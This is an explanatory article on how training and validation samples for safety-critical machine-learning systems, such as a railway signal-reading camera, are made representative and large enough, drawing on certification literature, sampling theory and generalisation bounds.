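# Representative training and validation samples for machine-learned systems, and the manual work of building them

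## Systems that learn from examples, and the argument about their samples

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect examples of the task, most often with the right answer attached to each, and run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs match those answers. Phones pick out faces in photographs this way, and radiologists use such systems to flag suspicious spots on X-rays. Makers of trains, cars and aircraft want to use the method for tasks where a wrong output can kill someone. To do so, they have to convince an outside assessor that the product is safe. Much of the assessment concerns where the examples came from, how many there are, who decided the answers, and whether the makers kept any back for a test.

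### Programmed and learned systems

A camera on the front of a train might have to tell whether the signal ahead is red or green. A programmer could write a rule by hand that finds the lamp, adds up the red light and the green light in that patch of the picture, and reports green if the green total exceeds the red by a certain margin. An assessor can read that rule, ask why that margin was chosen, and work out how fog would affect the result.

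The learned version has no such line. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, write out one of the simplest kinds, a small neural network, as a sum of N similar terms:

F(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂φ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the picture as a list of colour values, φ is a fixed curve, the same in every term, and the v's, w's and b's are the parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If F is above a cut-off, the system reports green. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels with three colour values per pixel makes x a list of 30,000 numbers, so with 100 terms the formula has about three million parameters, and networks in practical use are often much larger. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameter values. It runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers, shifts the parameters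 a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

Schäbe and Shubinsky, in *How to Properly Apply Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), call learned systems "very flexible models of mathematical statistics" and add that interpreting the parameters directly is difficult, if not impossible. No single weight stands for "red" or "fog". Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, writing for a French industry group in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), say that instructions essentially determine the behaviour of ordinary software, while data do so for a learned component. An assessor normally starts from a written specification of what a component should do. A learned component has no such document, and its specification is instead the set of training examples, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

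The answer recorded as correct for an example is its label. For the camera, the label is just the word "red" or "green", and usually a person supplies it. Other tasks need more detailed labels. To train a system that finds objects in street scenes, someone has to draw a box around each object in each image and name what is inside. The National Academies warn that a missing box, a badly placed one or a wrong name can damage performance. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. Delseny and colleagues consider only supervised systems that stop learning before they enter service, as a reasonable first step towards certification. The argument about samples is also easiest to follow for these systems.

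### The red and green signal

The camera example is a simplified version of a real project. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), written by a group that includes engineers from the French railway SNCF, describes a system that takes one colour image, with a box marking the signal to be read, and estimates what the signal shows. Train drivers read the signals now. The designers want a camera to do this so that the railway can leave its trackside equipment mostly unchanged.

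Real signals can mean more than stop or go. *FRSign* (2020), a public collection of French signal images by Harb and colleagues, lists many signals, including two red lights for a full stop, a single purple light for a maintenance stop, a yellow light for a warning, and a blinking green light for slowing to 160 kilometres an hour. Red and green are enough to show that one mistake is much more dangerous than the other, which is what matters for safety. Reading red as green sends the train past a stop signal, while reading green as red causes an unnecessary stop and a delay.

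A toy calculation shows how far a designer can trade one mistake for the other. Braband and Schäbe use a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement and a cut-off. Suppose the camera reduces each picture to one colour score, that red signals score 0 on average and green ones 10, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With the cut-off halfway, at 5, about 6 in 1,000 reds come out as green, and the same proportion of greens come out as red. Raising the cut-off to 8 reduces the first mistake to about 3 in 100,000 reds, but 16% of greens then come out as red and stop the train. A single accuracy figure that combines the two mistakes would hide this trade-off.

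The calculation works because the averages and spreads are given. In practice the designer has to estimate them from a sample of reds and a sample of greens, and, as Braband and Schäbe point out, the error figure then has to include the uncertainty of those estimates. This example has only four unknown numbers, compared with three million in the small network above.

The error rates also depend on the camera's operating domain (standards say "operational design domain"), which is the set of conditions it is meant for, such as places, weather, speeds and kinds of user. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, by day, in good weather. Picard and colleagues require their signal reader to work day and night. A domain can also end at a border, since most national railways have their own mix of signals. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal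 Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) covers French signals, and so needed a dataset built for that network. Once the domain is fixed, the camera has a failure probability, which is the chance that it gives a dangerous wrong answer on a case drawn from that domain.

### Three samples, and two meanings of "validation"

Developers divide their examples into three samples. The procedure sets the parameters from the training sample. Developers must also decide how many terms the formula should have, how long to train, and which of several finished versions to keep, and they make these choices by comparing versions on the tuning sample. They keep the validation sample out of development and use it to judge the finished system.

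Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use the word "validation" differently. Machine-learning engineers call the sample used for tuning the "validation set" and the sample used for the final test the "test set". To a safety engineer, validation means showing that a system is fit for its purpose, while verification means checking that it meets its specification. The National Academies describe validation as checking whether the right system was built, and verification as checking whether it was built correctly. So when a developer tells an assessor that the team validated the camera on 10,000 images, the assessor may hear that the team proved the camera fit for its purpose, when the developer means that the team used those images to pick the best of five versions. Usage is mixed even within the railway literature. Picard and colleagues write for certification engineers but use "learning,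 validation, and test datasets" in the machine-learning sense.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to end the confusion. Its glossary uses the terms training, tuning and test data, and the agency explains there that it avoids "validation" for tuning because its regulations already define the word. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the FDA also asks manufacturers not to use the word when describing training and tuning, in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

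### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level limits the probability of dangerous failure. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives two forms of the limit, per demand for functions that act only when needed and per hour for functions that run all the time. Braband and Schäbe give the per-demand limit as 0.1 for SIL 1 and 0.0001 for SIL 4. These figures are easier to picture, though a camera that meets a signal every few minutes would strictly come under the hourly limit. The level also determines how strict the development rules are, since stricter rules should let fewer design faults through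 (Delseny and colleagues). Analysts find the level by asking what happens when the function fails. They treat the system as a black box, so a learned system gets its level in the same way as any other. Picard and colleagues note that railway signalling counts as SIL 4.

### The argument

Hendrik Schäbe works in Cologne at TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, part of a large German inspection company, and Igor Shubinsky works in Moscow at NIIAS, a railway research institute. Their 2024 paper is five pages long and consists mostly of warnings about what learned systems cannot do. Its argument about samples is scattered through the paper and has six premises.

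1. The data almost entirely determine how a learned system behaves. Engineers can develop the camera's hardware and software by the book and still have nothing that works, because the system cannot operate until someone has trained it. Schäbe and Shubinsky therefore count the training sample as a third element of the product, next to hardware and software.

2. So the training sample must be representative and large. It should cover every situation that matters to the task, a requirement that needs a good deal of unpacking. The awkward part is knowing what matters. Developers turn to learning when they have no theory of the task, and without a theory it is hard to decide which examples are essential. The advice that Schäbe and Shubinsky can offer is to make the sample as large as possible and to accompany the collecting with a rough analysis of the factors that might count.

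3. A good fit to the training sample does not show good prediction. A formula with enough parameters can reproduce almost any set of past cases and still fail on the next one. Their example is weather models that describe past weather well and forecast badly. They also mention chance correlations: test ten unrelated factors at 90% confidence and on average one will look related. A network may contain hundreds of such relations, and nobody would notice the false ones.

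4. So a second sample is needed, independent of the first and representative as well. Schäbe and Shubinsky want it "completely diverse" from the training sample. They see a difficulty at once, which is that some special cases belong in both samples and may have turned up only once. If the developers own a single recording of a red signal half hidden by snow, they can train on it or test with it.

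5. Building both samples takes a great deal of manual work. Someone has to film the signals in all the relevant conditions and record what each one showed. Schäbe and Shubinsky state this in half a sentence and give no figures. Medical regulators describe a similar burden in IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from their international forum, where the sheer volume of training data makes selecting, labelling and checking it hard to scale up.

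6. For high safety levels the second sample is hard to obtain in practice. Any learned system needs one, but for a safety function it has to carry a statistical proof that dangerous errors are rarer than the level allows, and the rarer they must be, the more cases it takes to show it. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, Schäbe and Shubinsky write, the necessary sizes are "practically difficult to obtain".

If all six hold, the labour of collecting and labelling samples limits which safety-critical systems anyone can validate by testing. Schäbe and Shubinsky still explicitly allow learned systems in safety functions, provided that somebody maintains a proof of safety, though they prefer them as assistants whose results a developer checks.

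### Where the argument comes from

The gap between fit and prediction is the oldest part. Schäbe and Shubinsky take it from Vladimir Vapnik, who worked out a mathematical theory of learning with Alexey Chervonenkis; their Russian book on pattern recognition came out in 1974. The theory separates two quantities. One is the average error of a formula f on the n examples in hand, the empirical risk R̂(f). The other is its average error over all new cases from the same source, the risk R(f), which nobody can observe. Delseny and colleagues give the general form of the results that connect them: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

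R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε

where the allowance ε depends on the number of examples, on the formula and on δ, the accepted chance of having drawn a misleading sample. In Vapnik's version the allowance grows with the flexibility of the family of formulas and shrinks as n grows. The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from the very source that will produce the future cases. This is the mathematical root of the words "representative" and "independent" in the premises.

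Premise 6 comes from a more practical field, railway assessment. Before anyone can apply for safety approval of a European railway system, an independent assessor must examine the system and its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. One accepted kind of evidence for existing software is a long record of service without failure, known as "proven in use". Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million failure-free hours and remark that such records are hard to accumulate. Schäbe and Shubinsky apply the same statistical idea to learned systems, using the second sample in place of the service record.

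Jens Braband, of the train and signalling maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe had laid most of the groundwork in that 2020 paper. They asked what would follow if machine learning were only large-scale curve fitting, and took fitting a straight line to a set of points as their example. They illustrated it with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have the same summary statistics to at least two decimal places and the same fitted line. When they are plotted, however, one follows a curve, one has a single outlier, and in one the slope depends entirely on a single distant measurement. Braband and Schäbe concluded, among other things, that the training data must be representative of the real data.

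In 2020, the data were one item on the assessor's list, and the main work was checking the model itself. By 2024, the data had become more important than the model. Schäbe and Shubinsky write that a learned system is like a brute-force attack on a problem, and that the training sample "becomes much more important than the method itself".

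## What makes a sample representative

Schäbe and Shubinsky want both the training and validation samples to be representative, meaning that each should cover every situation that matters. Many statisticians would define the word differently. The American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected uses of "representative sample" from scientific and everyday writing and published the results in four papers in 1979 and 1980. They found nine definitions in common use, according to the online statistics text *Statistics and language*.

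Some of the nine meanings of "representative" are of little help to an assessor. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, discuss six of them in relation to machine learning. Some writers use the word only as praise, to make the data sound trustworthy without giving a reason. Others use it to mean a typical specimen, or, in scientific papers, as a placeholder for a sampling method they describe later. The other three meanings are a random draw, a miniature and coverage. A safety argument needs all three at different points.

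### A random draw, a miniature and coverage

Suppose a railway could list all ten million times a train approached a signal last year, and developers wanted a sample of them for the red-and-green camera.

A random draw selects encounters by lottery, so nothing about an encounter affects its chance of selection. The phrase "random draw" describes how the sample was chosen and doesn't guarantee what it contains, since a lottery can produce a lopsided result. *Statistics and language* points out that if values spread evenly around their average, five randomly drawn values will all be above it about once in 32 tries.

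A sample is a miniature if it has the same proportions as the whole. If 3% of the encounters took place in fog, 3% of the pictures in a miniature show fog. Coverage requires at least one example of every relevant kind of encounter, in any proportion. A sample in which 20% of the pictures show fog may therefore have excellent coverage and still be a poor miniature.

People have argued about these meanings for over a century. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could survey part of a population instead of counting everybody, and promised an "approximate miniature". One critic answered that calculation could not replace the real observation of facts. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes two methods Kiaer tried. One selected people by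 arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, to keep the surveyors' preferences from affecting the choice. The other used the census to choose districts that matched the country's industries and geography, and relied on the surveyors to visit rich and poor homes as well as middle-class ones.

In 1934 Jerzy Neyman largely settled the matter in favour of random selection. He saw difficulties in defining a representative sample, so he defined a representative method instead. Under the theory that grew out of this work, members of the population can have unequal chances of selection, as long as the statistician knows those chances and corrects for them with weights. So the developers may film far more fog than trains meet, provided they know how much more and correct for it.

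A sample cannot be a perfect miniature of a population, because it would have to match the population on every property and every combination of properties, including those nobody has thought of. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a huge public collection of labelled photographs. The researchers could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender left too few pictures in each group.

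Machine-learning researchers mostly aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Coverage was the stated aim in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, while only 14% and 31% described their sample as a miniature of the population. Twelve papers claimed representativeness without any justification. Coverage is a sensible aim for many purposes, but accuracy measured on a dataset built for coverage is an average over a mix of cases that may not occur anywhere else.

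### One classifier, three accuracy figures

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows the effect with a program that tells dogs from cats. It gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. The maker wants to promise customers in Germany an accuracy of 90%, and the customer hires two experienced testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures. One of them picks 100 dogs and 900 cats, and measures

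(100 × 85% + 900 × 95%) / 1,000 = 94%

The other tester picks 900 dogs and 100 cats and gets 86% accuracy. One tester would therefore accept the program and the other would reject it, though neither made a measurement error. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a thousand random pictures would show about 429 dogs and 571 cats, and the program's accuracy on those is 90.7%.

Both testers can repair their results without taking a single new picture. They calculate the accuracy for dogs and for cats separately and combine the two in the German proportions:

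3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%

Reweighting makes the result less precise. The tester with only 100 dogs has an imprecise figure for dogs, and that figure now counts for three sevenths of the total. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. The reweighted thousand is therefore only as precise as about 325 pictures in the right proportions. Reweighting also needs some pictures of every class, and it corrects only the imbalance that the testers know about. If all the dogs were photographed in a studio, the corrected figure would still be wrong for dogs in the street.

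For a safety function the differences can be much larger than a few points. Suppose the camera misreads 1 red signal in 100,000 in ordinary weather and 1 in 100 in snow, and that 1 in 1,000 red signals is encountered in snow. Its failure probability on red signals is about 2 in 100,000, half due to snow. A sample made for coverage, with equal numbers of snowy and ordinary pictures, would give an estimate of about 1 in 200, which is 250 times too high. A sample with no snow would give half the true figure.

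A miniature gets the average right but contains few examples of rare conditions. Among 10,000 red signals in the real proportions, only ten would be in snow, and there is a 90% chance that the camera would read all ten correctly. The developers would then learn almost nothing about the condition that causes half the danger. It is better to film many signals in snow and then weight those results by snow's real share of one in a thousand. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, recommend this kind of stratified sampling, in which the tester measures the failure rate for each class and averages the rates, weighted by how common each class is.

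Sometimes a limit on the average error rate is the wrong requirement, even if the average is measured correctly. Wiesbrock imagines a system that must miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, and the system would pass. Wiesbrock argues that the limit has to hold for each group separately, so the tester needs enough cases from each.

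### Size does not cure bias

A sample does not become representative just by being large. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng quantified this in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), starting from an identity that holds for any sample from a finite population, however it was collected.

Take the ten million encounters again. Give each one a value G, which is 1 if the camera would misread the signal and 0 if it would not. Give each one a second value R, which is 1 if the encounter is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The average of R over all encounters is f, the share of the population in the sample. The average of G within the sample equals the average of R × G over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves

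error = (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, and a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. For a value like R, which is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G, and ρ for the correlation, gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly an encounter's chance of entering the sample correlates with the quantity the developers want to measure. The identity is algebraic and requires no assumptions about probability, only that the recorded values are correct.

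Meng's main example is the US presidential election of 2016. By Meng's own rough guess, the polls of the last weeks together had answers from up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. Once the votes were in, it was possible to work out ρ for one large survey, and for support for Donald Trump it was about −0.005. That looks negligible. It means, roughly, that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered and 1.05% of everybody else. With f at 0.01 the square root is 9.95, and with voters split about evenly σ is 0.5, so the size of the error is

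0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025

or two and a half percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 0.025. The 2.3 million answers are therefore worth about 400 random ones. Yet the usual formula, which assumes a random sample, would give 2.3 million answers a margin of error below 0.07 of a point. Meng sums this up as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

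A sample is worth approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ² random answers, where f is the share of the population in the sample and ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer is. For a given correlation, the sample's worth therefore depends on the share of the population it includes, not on the number of answers. Even if half of all eligible voters answered, about 115 million people, a correlation of 0.05 would make the sample worth at most 400 random answers.

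Random sampling works so well because it keeps ρ tiny. On average ρ is zero, and its typical size is one divided by the square root of the population, or about 0.00007 for the American electorate. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose the camera would misread the signal on 1,000 of the ten million encounters, and the developers have recordings of 100,000 encounters. A random sample would contain about ten of the failures. Here σ is about 0.01, and with a ρ of −0.001 the error is −0.001 × 9.95 × 0.01, or about −0.0001. This error is as large as the failure probability itself, so the sample contains no failures. That would happen if the crews did not record on the days when the camera does badly.

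Nobody can detect such a correlation from the sample alone, because every case in it has R = 1. Weights help if the developers know roughly how likely each kind of encounter was to be recorded, but Meng warns that such estimates are usually too crude to bring ρ close to what a lottery would give. The most promising way to estimate ρ is to use similar data for which the true values later became known, as they do after an election. The figure of 0.005 is for people who answer polls, and ρ may be higher or lower for recordings from trains.

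### Comparing a sample with the operating domain

Developers of a railway camera can rarely sample at random from all future encounters, so they have to describe the operating domain and compare their sample with that description. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the domain, their properties and the relations between them. The modeller splits each property into a few ranges, and each combination of ranges forms a class with its own probability. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology. In the pet example, if 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class of black dogs has a probability of 1/7.

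A railway is harder to model. Wiesbrock's demonstration describes a line as a chain of segments, each with a length class and a curvature class, and adds signals, weather, stations, forests and road crossings. Ten properties with four ranges each produce more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to look up every probability. So the modeller enters only how common each range is on its own and simple rules for how one property affects another, such as that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then computes the probabilities of the combinations.

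Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes until the system probably has the same failure rate throughout each one (the "uniformity hypothesis"). It then no longer matters which members of a class end up in the sample. "Snow" is probably too broad a class, because the camera is unlikely to do equally well in light flurries and with snow stuck to the lens. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could divide the classes this way systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making them as fine as possible.

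Testers can use a finished model to draw test cases in the right proportions or to reweight existing results. They can also check a training sample by sorting a random selection of its pictures into the classes and testing whether the counts fit the model. If the sorting takes too long, they can merge classes, for instance light green, green and dark green into green. The railway model is greatly simplified, since its cars do not slow down before a crossing and all their speeds are equally likely.

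*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on real test data. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, wanted a method that would satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which expects applicants to show that their data are complete and representative but sets no numerical thresholds. Their test case was a pair of neural networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the first by turning and the second by climbing or descending. For each network they had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, though rows from the same simulated encounter are not independent. They divided the range of each input, such as the difference in altitude, into bins, usually 100.

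Their criterion has two stages, which correspond to coverage and to a miniature. In the first, every bin must contain at least one row. In the second, the share of rows in each bin must be close to a target share. Writing P for the target share of a bin and Q for the observed share, they measure the distance in two ways:

KL divergence = sum over all bins of P × log(P/Q)

Cramér's V = √(sum over all bins of (Q − P)²/P)

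The KL divergence and V are both zero for a perfect match. The KL divergence reacts strongly to bins that are nearly empty but should be well filled, while V measures the overall mismatch. As a rule of thumb, Stefani and colleagues call a KL divergence below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.5 or more a failure; for V, the limits are 0.1 and 0.4. On their scale, the tester's sample of 100 dogs and 900 cats would be poor by KL divergence (0.36) and a failure by V (0.66).

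They had first tried the chi-squared test, which is the standard test of whether data fit a distribution and one that EASA suggests. It was useless here because the chi-squared statistic is V² multiplied by the number of rows, so with enough rows even a trivial mismatch counts as significant. The test rejected the time remaining until the aircraft are closest, even though the way the simulations ran had spread that input almost perfectly evenly.

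Four of the eight inputs examined passed both stages. The other four failed the first stage because they had empty bins. The most instructive of these is the difference in altitude, for which the sample had nearly every kind of case, though in the wrong proportions. The data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled about 90% of the bins, but most rows lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a broad bell curve reaching 2,800 feet in both directions. The KL divergence was 1.04.

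The published values of V seem to be roughly ten times too small. For small mismatches, V² should be about twice the KL divergence. The distance between the aircraft has a KL divergence of 0.0236, which implies a V of about 0.2, but the paper gives 0.0212. For the time until the climbing or descending aircraft is closest to the other, the paper gives a V of 0.0013. With 1.97 million rows, that implies a chi-squared value of about 3. Chance alone would produce about 99, so the test should have accepted these data, but it rejected them. If the published values are too small by that much, the match for the distance between the aircraft is on the border between good and moderate rather than excellent.

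A larger gap in the method is that it is applied to each input separately. A set of signal pictures could include the right share taken at night and the right share taken in snow, but none taken on a snowy night. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations of inputs to a separate check for completeness.

EASA had already paid a consortium of Airbus Protect and two French partners to spend two years on a broad search for better tools. The consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), lists more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. The consortium reviewed over 80 references and tested the most promising methods on tables, images and recorded speech. No method could isolate even a few of the factors, and the results for speech were no help. The consortium found the methods useful for organising an assessment,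 but described their output as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous analysis by experts.

### The circularity objection

All these comparisons need a target that someone has to supply, and the result can depend heavily on it. For altitude, Stefani and colleagues had no suitable records of real flights, so they assumed the broad bell curve. They concede that real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude, as their data did, so the failure may be partly due to the target.

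A more general objection is that we can only show that a sample resembles a population if we already know the population, and then it is hard to see why we need the sample. *Statistics and language* raises the same objection to the idea of a sample as a miniature of the population, because that idea assumes that key features of the population are known and then treats them as uncertain.

The objection loses much of its force once we separate how often a condition occurs from how often the system fails under it. To reweight the pet pictures, the testers needed the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, which they could look up. They did not need to know beforehand how well the program recognises dogs, because the pictures were meant to measure that. Similarly, a railway can use weather records and timetables to work out how often its trains run in snow, and the sample then only has to show how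 well the camera works in snow.

This works for the properties on the list. For all the others, the developers have to hope that a sample which matches on the known properties will match on the unknown ones. Kiaer hoped so, and later statisticians turned the idea into a method that relies on correlation. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which a statistician estimates the average length of people's right arms by choosing people whose left arms are of average length. The lengths of people's left and right arms are unusually closely correlated. In real surveys the correlations were often weaker, and people who used the method ran into trouble.

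The statistician Margaret Hogg, a firm advocate of random sampling, wrote that only a random sample lets one argue from the properties one has checked to those that nobody can check. A random draw does not need a list of properties, because it treats them all alike. It can still produce a bad sample by chance, but statisticians can calculate that risk. The main difficulty for a railway is that a random draw needs access to the whole population, and next winter's encounters have not happened yet. The nearest practical substitute is to fit recorders to ordinary trains and draw at random from everything they record, which gives a random sample of last year's encounters on those lines.

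A rough target can be good enough. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer gave an accuracy of about 0.955. They chose test pictures from the dataset in several ways. When every combination of attributes was equally likely, the measured accuracy clearly differed from the developer's figure. When they estimated how common each attribute is, using statistics from the web and their own experience, the result was much closer, and about as close as with the true frequencies in the dataset. Estimating how the attributes depend on one another brought it closer still. However, they drew their test pictures from the training sample, so the experiment only shows agreement with the developer's figure on the developer's own data, and not that the network would be equally accurate on real streets.

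Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that a claim of representativeness is easier to refute than to prove. They mention a 2011 study which showed that American Twitter users were not representative of the population, because they differed from it in geography, gender and race. Likewise, an assessor who finds a clear mismatch between a sample and reliable figures has good reason to ask the developers for more data, but a match on the properties compared doesn't show that the sample is representative in other respects.

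### Cases that never enter the data

Collecting more data will not supply every missing case. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people from nine organisations who build AI systems or supply data for them, more than half of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. To them, a representative dataset was mainly one that covered the situations in which the system has to behave safely.

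One of them, who was responsible for a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, said that the most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment in the car. A team can study 10,000 recorded crashes and think it understands crashes while missing the most important 10%, which account for 95% of the fatal accidents. The percentages are one person's spoken estimate, but the mechanism is clear. In Meng's terms, R is 0 because the crash was severe, so the gap is directly related to what the team wants to study. Recording more cars would add more minor crashes without filling the gap.

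The MLEAP Consortium recommends using a trained model's behaviour as feedback to improve the dataset. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that their team does something similar by rechecking recordings on which the model does unusually badly. This finds many wrong labels, but it does not reveal which kinds of recordings are missing, because the model can only do badly on recordings that exist and has the same gaps as the data it learned from.

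The team can discover the gap only by looking outside its own data, for example by comparing its recordings with police figures for fatal accidents. Those figures would also give the severe crashes their proper weight, but the team would still have no measured failure rate to multiply by that weight. A tester who knows that three sevenths of the animals are dogs but has no pictures of dogs would have the same problem.

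## Why the training sample must be large

Schäbe and Shubinsky also want the training sample to be large, partly because a very flexible formula can fit a small sample in many wrong ways, and partly because small samples seldom include rare situations.

### Data of a known form

Engineers who know the mathematical form of their data can manage with few examples. Schäbe and Shubinsky mention numbers that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The average and standard deviation of such a sample are called sufficient statistics because they contain everything the sample can reveal about the curve. A network trained on the same numbers would learn without using the knowledge that they follow a bell curve, so it would need more examples.

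The colour-score camera, like Braband and Schäbe's classifier, is a case of this kind. It has only four numbers to estimate, an average and a spread for each colour, and only the two for red signals affect the dangerous mistake. To allow for a limited sample, Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with the unfavourable end of its confidence interval, calculate the error from these values, and add the chance that the intervals are wrong. They reserve half of the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 for the hardware and split the rest into 0.025 for the calculated error and 0.0125 for each of two confidence intervals.

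If red signals score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the cut-off is 5, this recipe requires about 120 pictures of red signals. Dividing the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 in the same way requires about 1,500 pictures and a cut-off of 9. With that cut-off, the train would also stop at 31% of green signals.

The calculation that puts the requirement for SIL 4 at only 1,500 pictures assumes that the scores follow a bell curve out to 4.5 standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,500 will rarely contain a score even four standard deviations above the average, so it can't confirm the assumption where it matters most. Braband and Schäbe warn that the bell curve "can't be taken for granted" and call their example academic for that reason.

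### The price of flexibility

Nobody knows the mathematical form of raw pictures of signals, so developers use a formula that can take almost any form. In *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, Condurache, who works for the car supplier Bosch, gives a short derivation showing why such a formula needs so many training examples.

Suppose training picks one formula from a finite number H of candidates, and call a candidate bad if its true error rate is above ε. The chance that one particular bad candidate handles n independent examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). With H candidates, the chance that at least one bad candidate gets a perfect score by luck is at most

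H × e^(−εn)

If the developers accept a probability δ of being fooled in this way, they need

n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Computers often store a number in 32 bits. A formula with four parameters then has 2 to the power of 128 possible versions, while the small network with three million parameters has 2 to the power of 96 million. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 1%, the developers would need about 9,200 examples for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. Every extra parameter adds candidates, and each candidate is another chance of a lucky fit.

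This calculation covers only formulas that make no mistakes on the training sample. When a formula does make some, its observed error rate fluctuates around the true one, and such fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the sample size. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's classical bound also replaces the count of candidates with the VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that a family of formulas can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a page have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points in all eight ways (unless they lie in a row) but cannot do so for four. Delseny and colleagues give the bound in this form:

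R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + C₁√(VC/n) + C₂√(ln(1/δ)/n)

In words, the true error is at most the error on the training sample, plus one allowance for the model's flexibility and another for an unlucky sample. C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. Because n is under the square root, making the allowances ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples.

Delseny and colleagues work out a case with a VC dimension of 100,000, which is small for a modern network, and an allowance of 1 in 100,000. It requires at least about 10¹⁵ examples. Filming them at one picture a second would take 32 million years. If the network makes no mistakes in training, the allowance shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The version of the bound that Condurache gives for this case requires about a trillion examples, which is still too many to collect. Delseny and colleagues call the approach "theoretically correct but practically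 intractable".

### Rare situations

A system can have very good average accuracy and still fail in rare situations. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a signal half covered by snow. A camera that misreads all of those frames but reads the others correctly is still right 99.99% of the time, so correcting the mistake in training would barely improve its average.

To collect 100 such frames, the developers need a million frames on average, or 1.17 million for a 95% chance of getting at least 100. At 25 frames a second, a million frames is only 11 hours of video, but all 100 could show the same signal, in view for four seconds. The developers want 100 different encounters with half-covered signals, and if those make up one encounter in 10,000, they need a million encounters. A train that meets a signal every three minutes, 14 hours a day, has about 100,000 encounters a year, so ten trains would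 have to record for roughly a year. If the developers also want 100 cases in which the low sun shines on the snow, and that happens at one half-covered signal in 50, they need nearly 500 trains recording for a year.

Condurache lists these missing cases, the "long tail" of the data, among the main safety concerns of machine learning, and doubts that a limited number of collection campaigns can supply them when a task is very varied. Condurache proposes collecting data throughout the system's life, picking out the cases it handles badly, and retraining it until no further round is needed, but concedes that the engineering effort may become large. A railway could at least begin safely by running the camera on ordinary trains while the drivers still read the signals.

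### Networks with more parameters than examples

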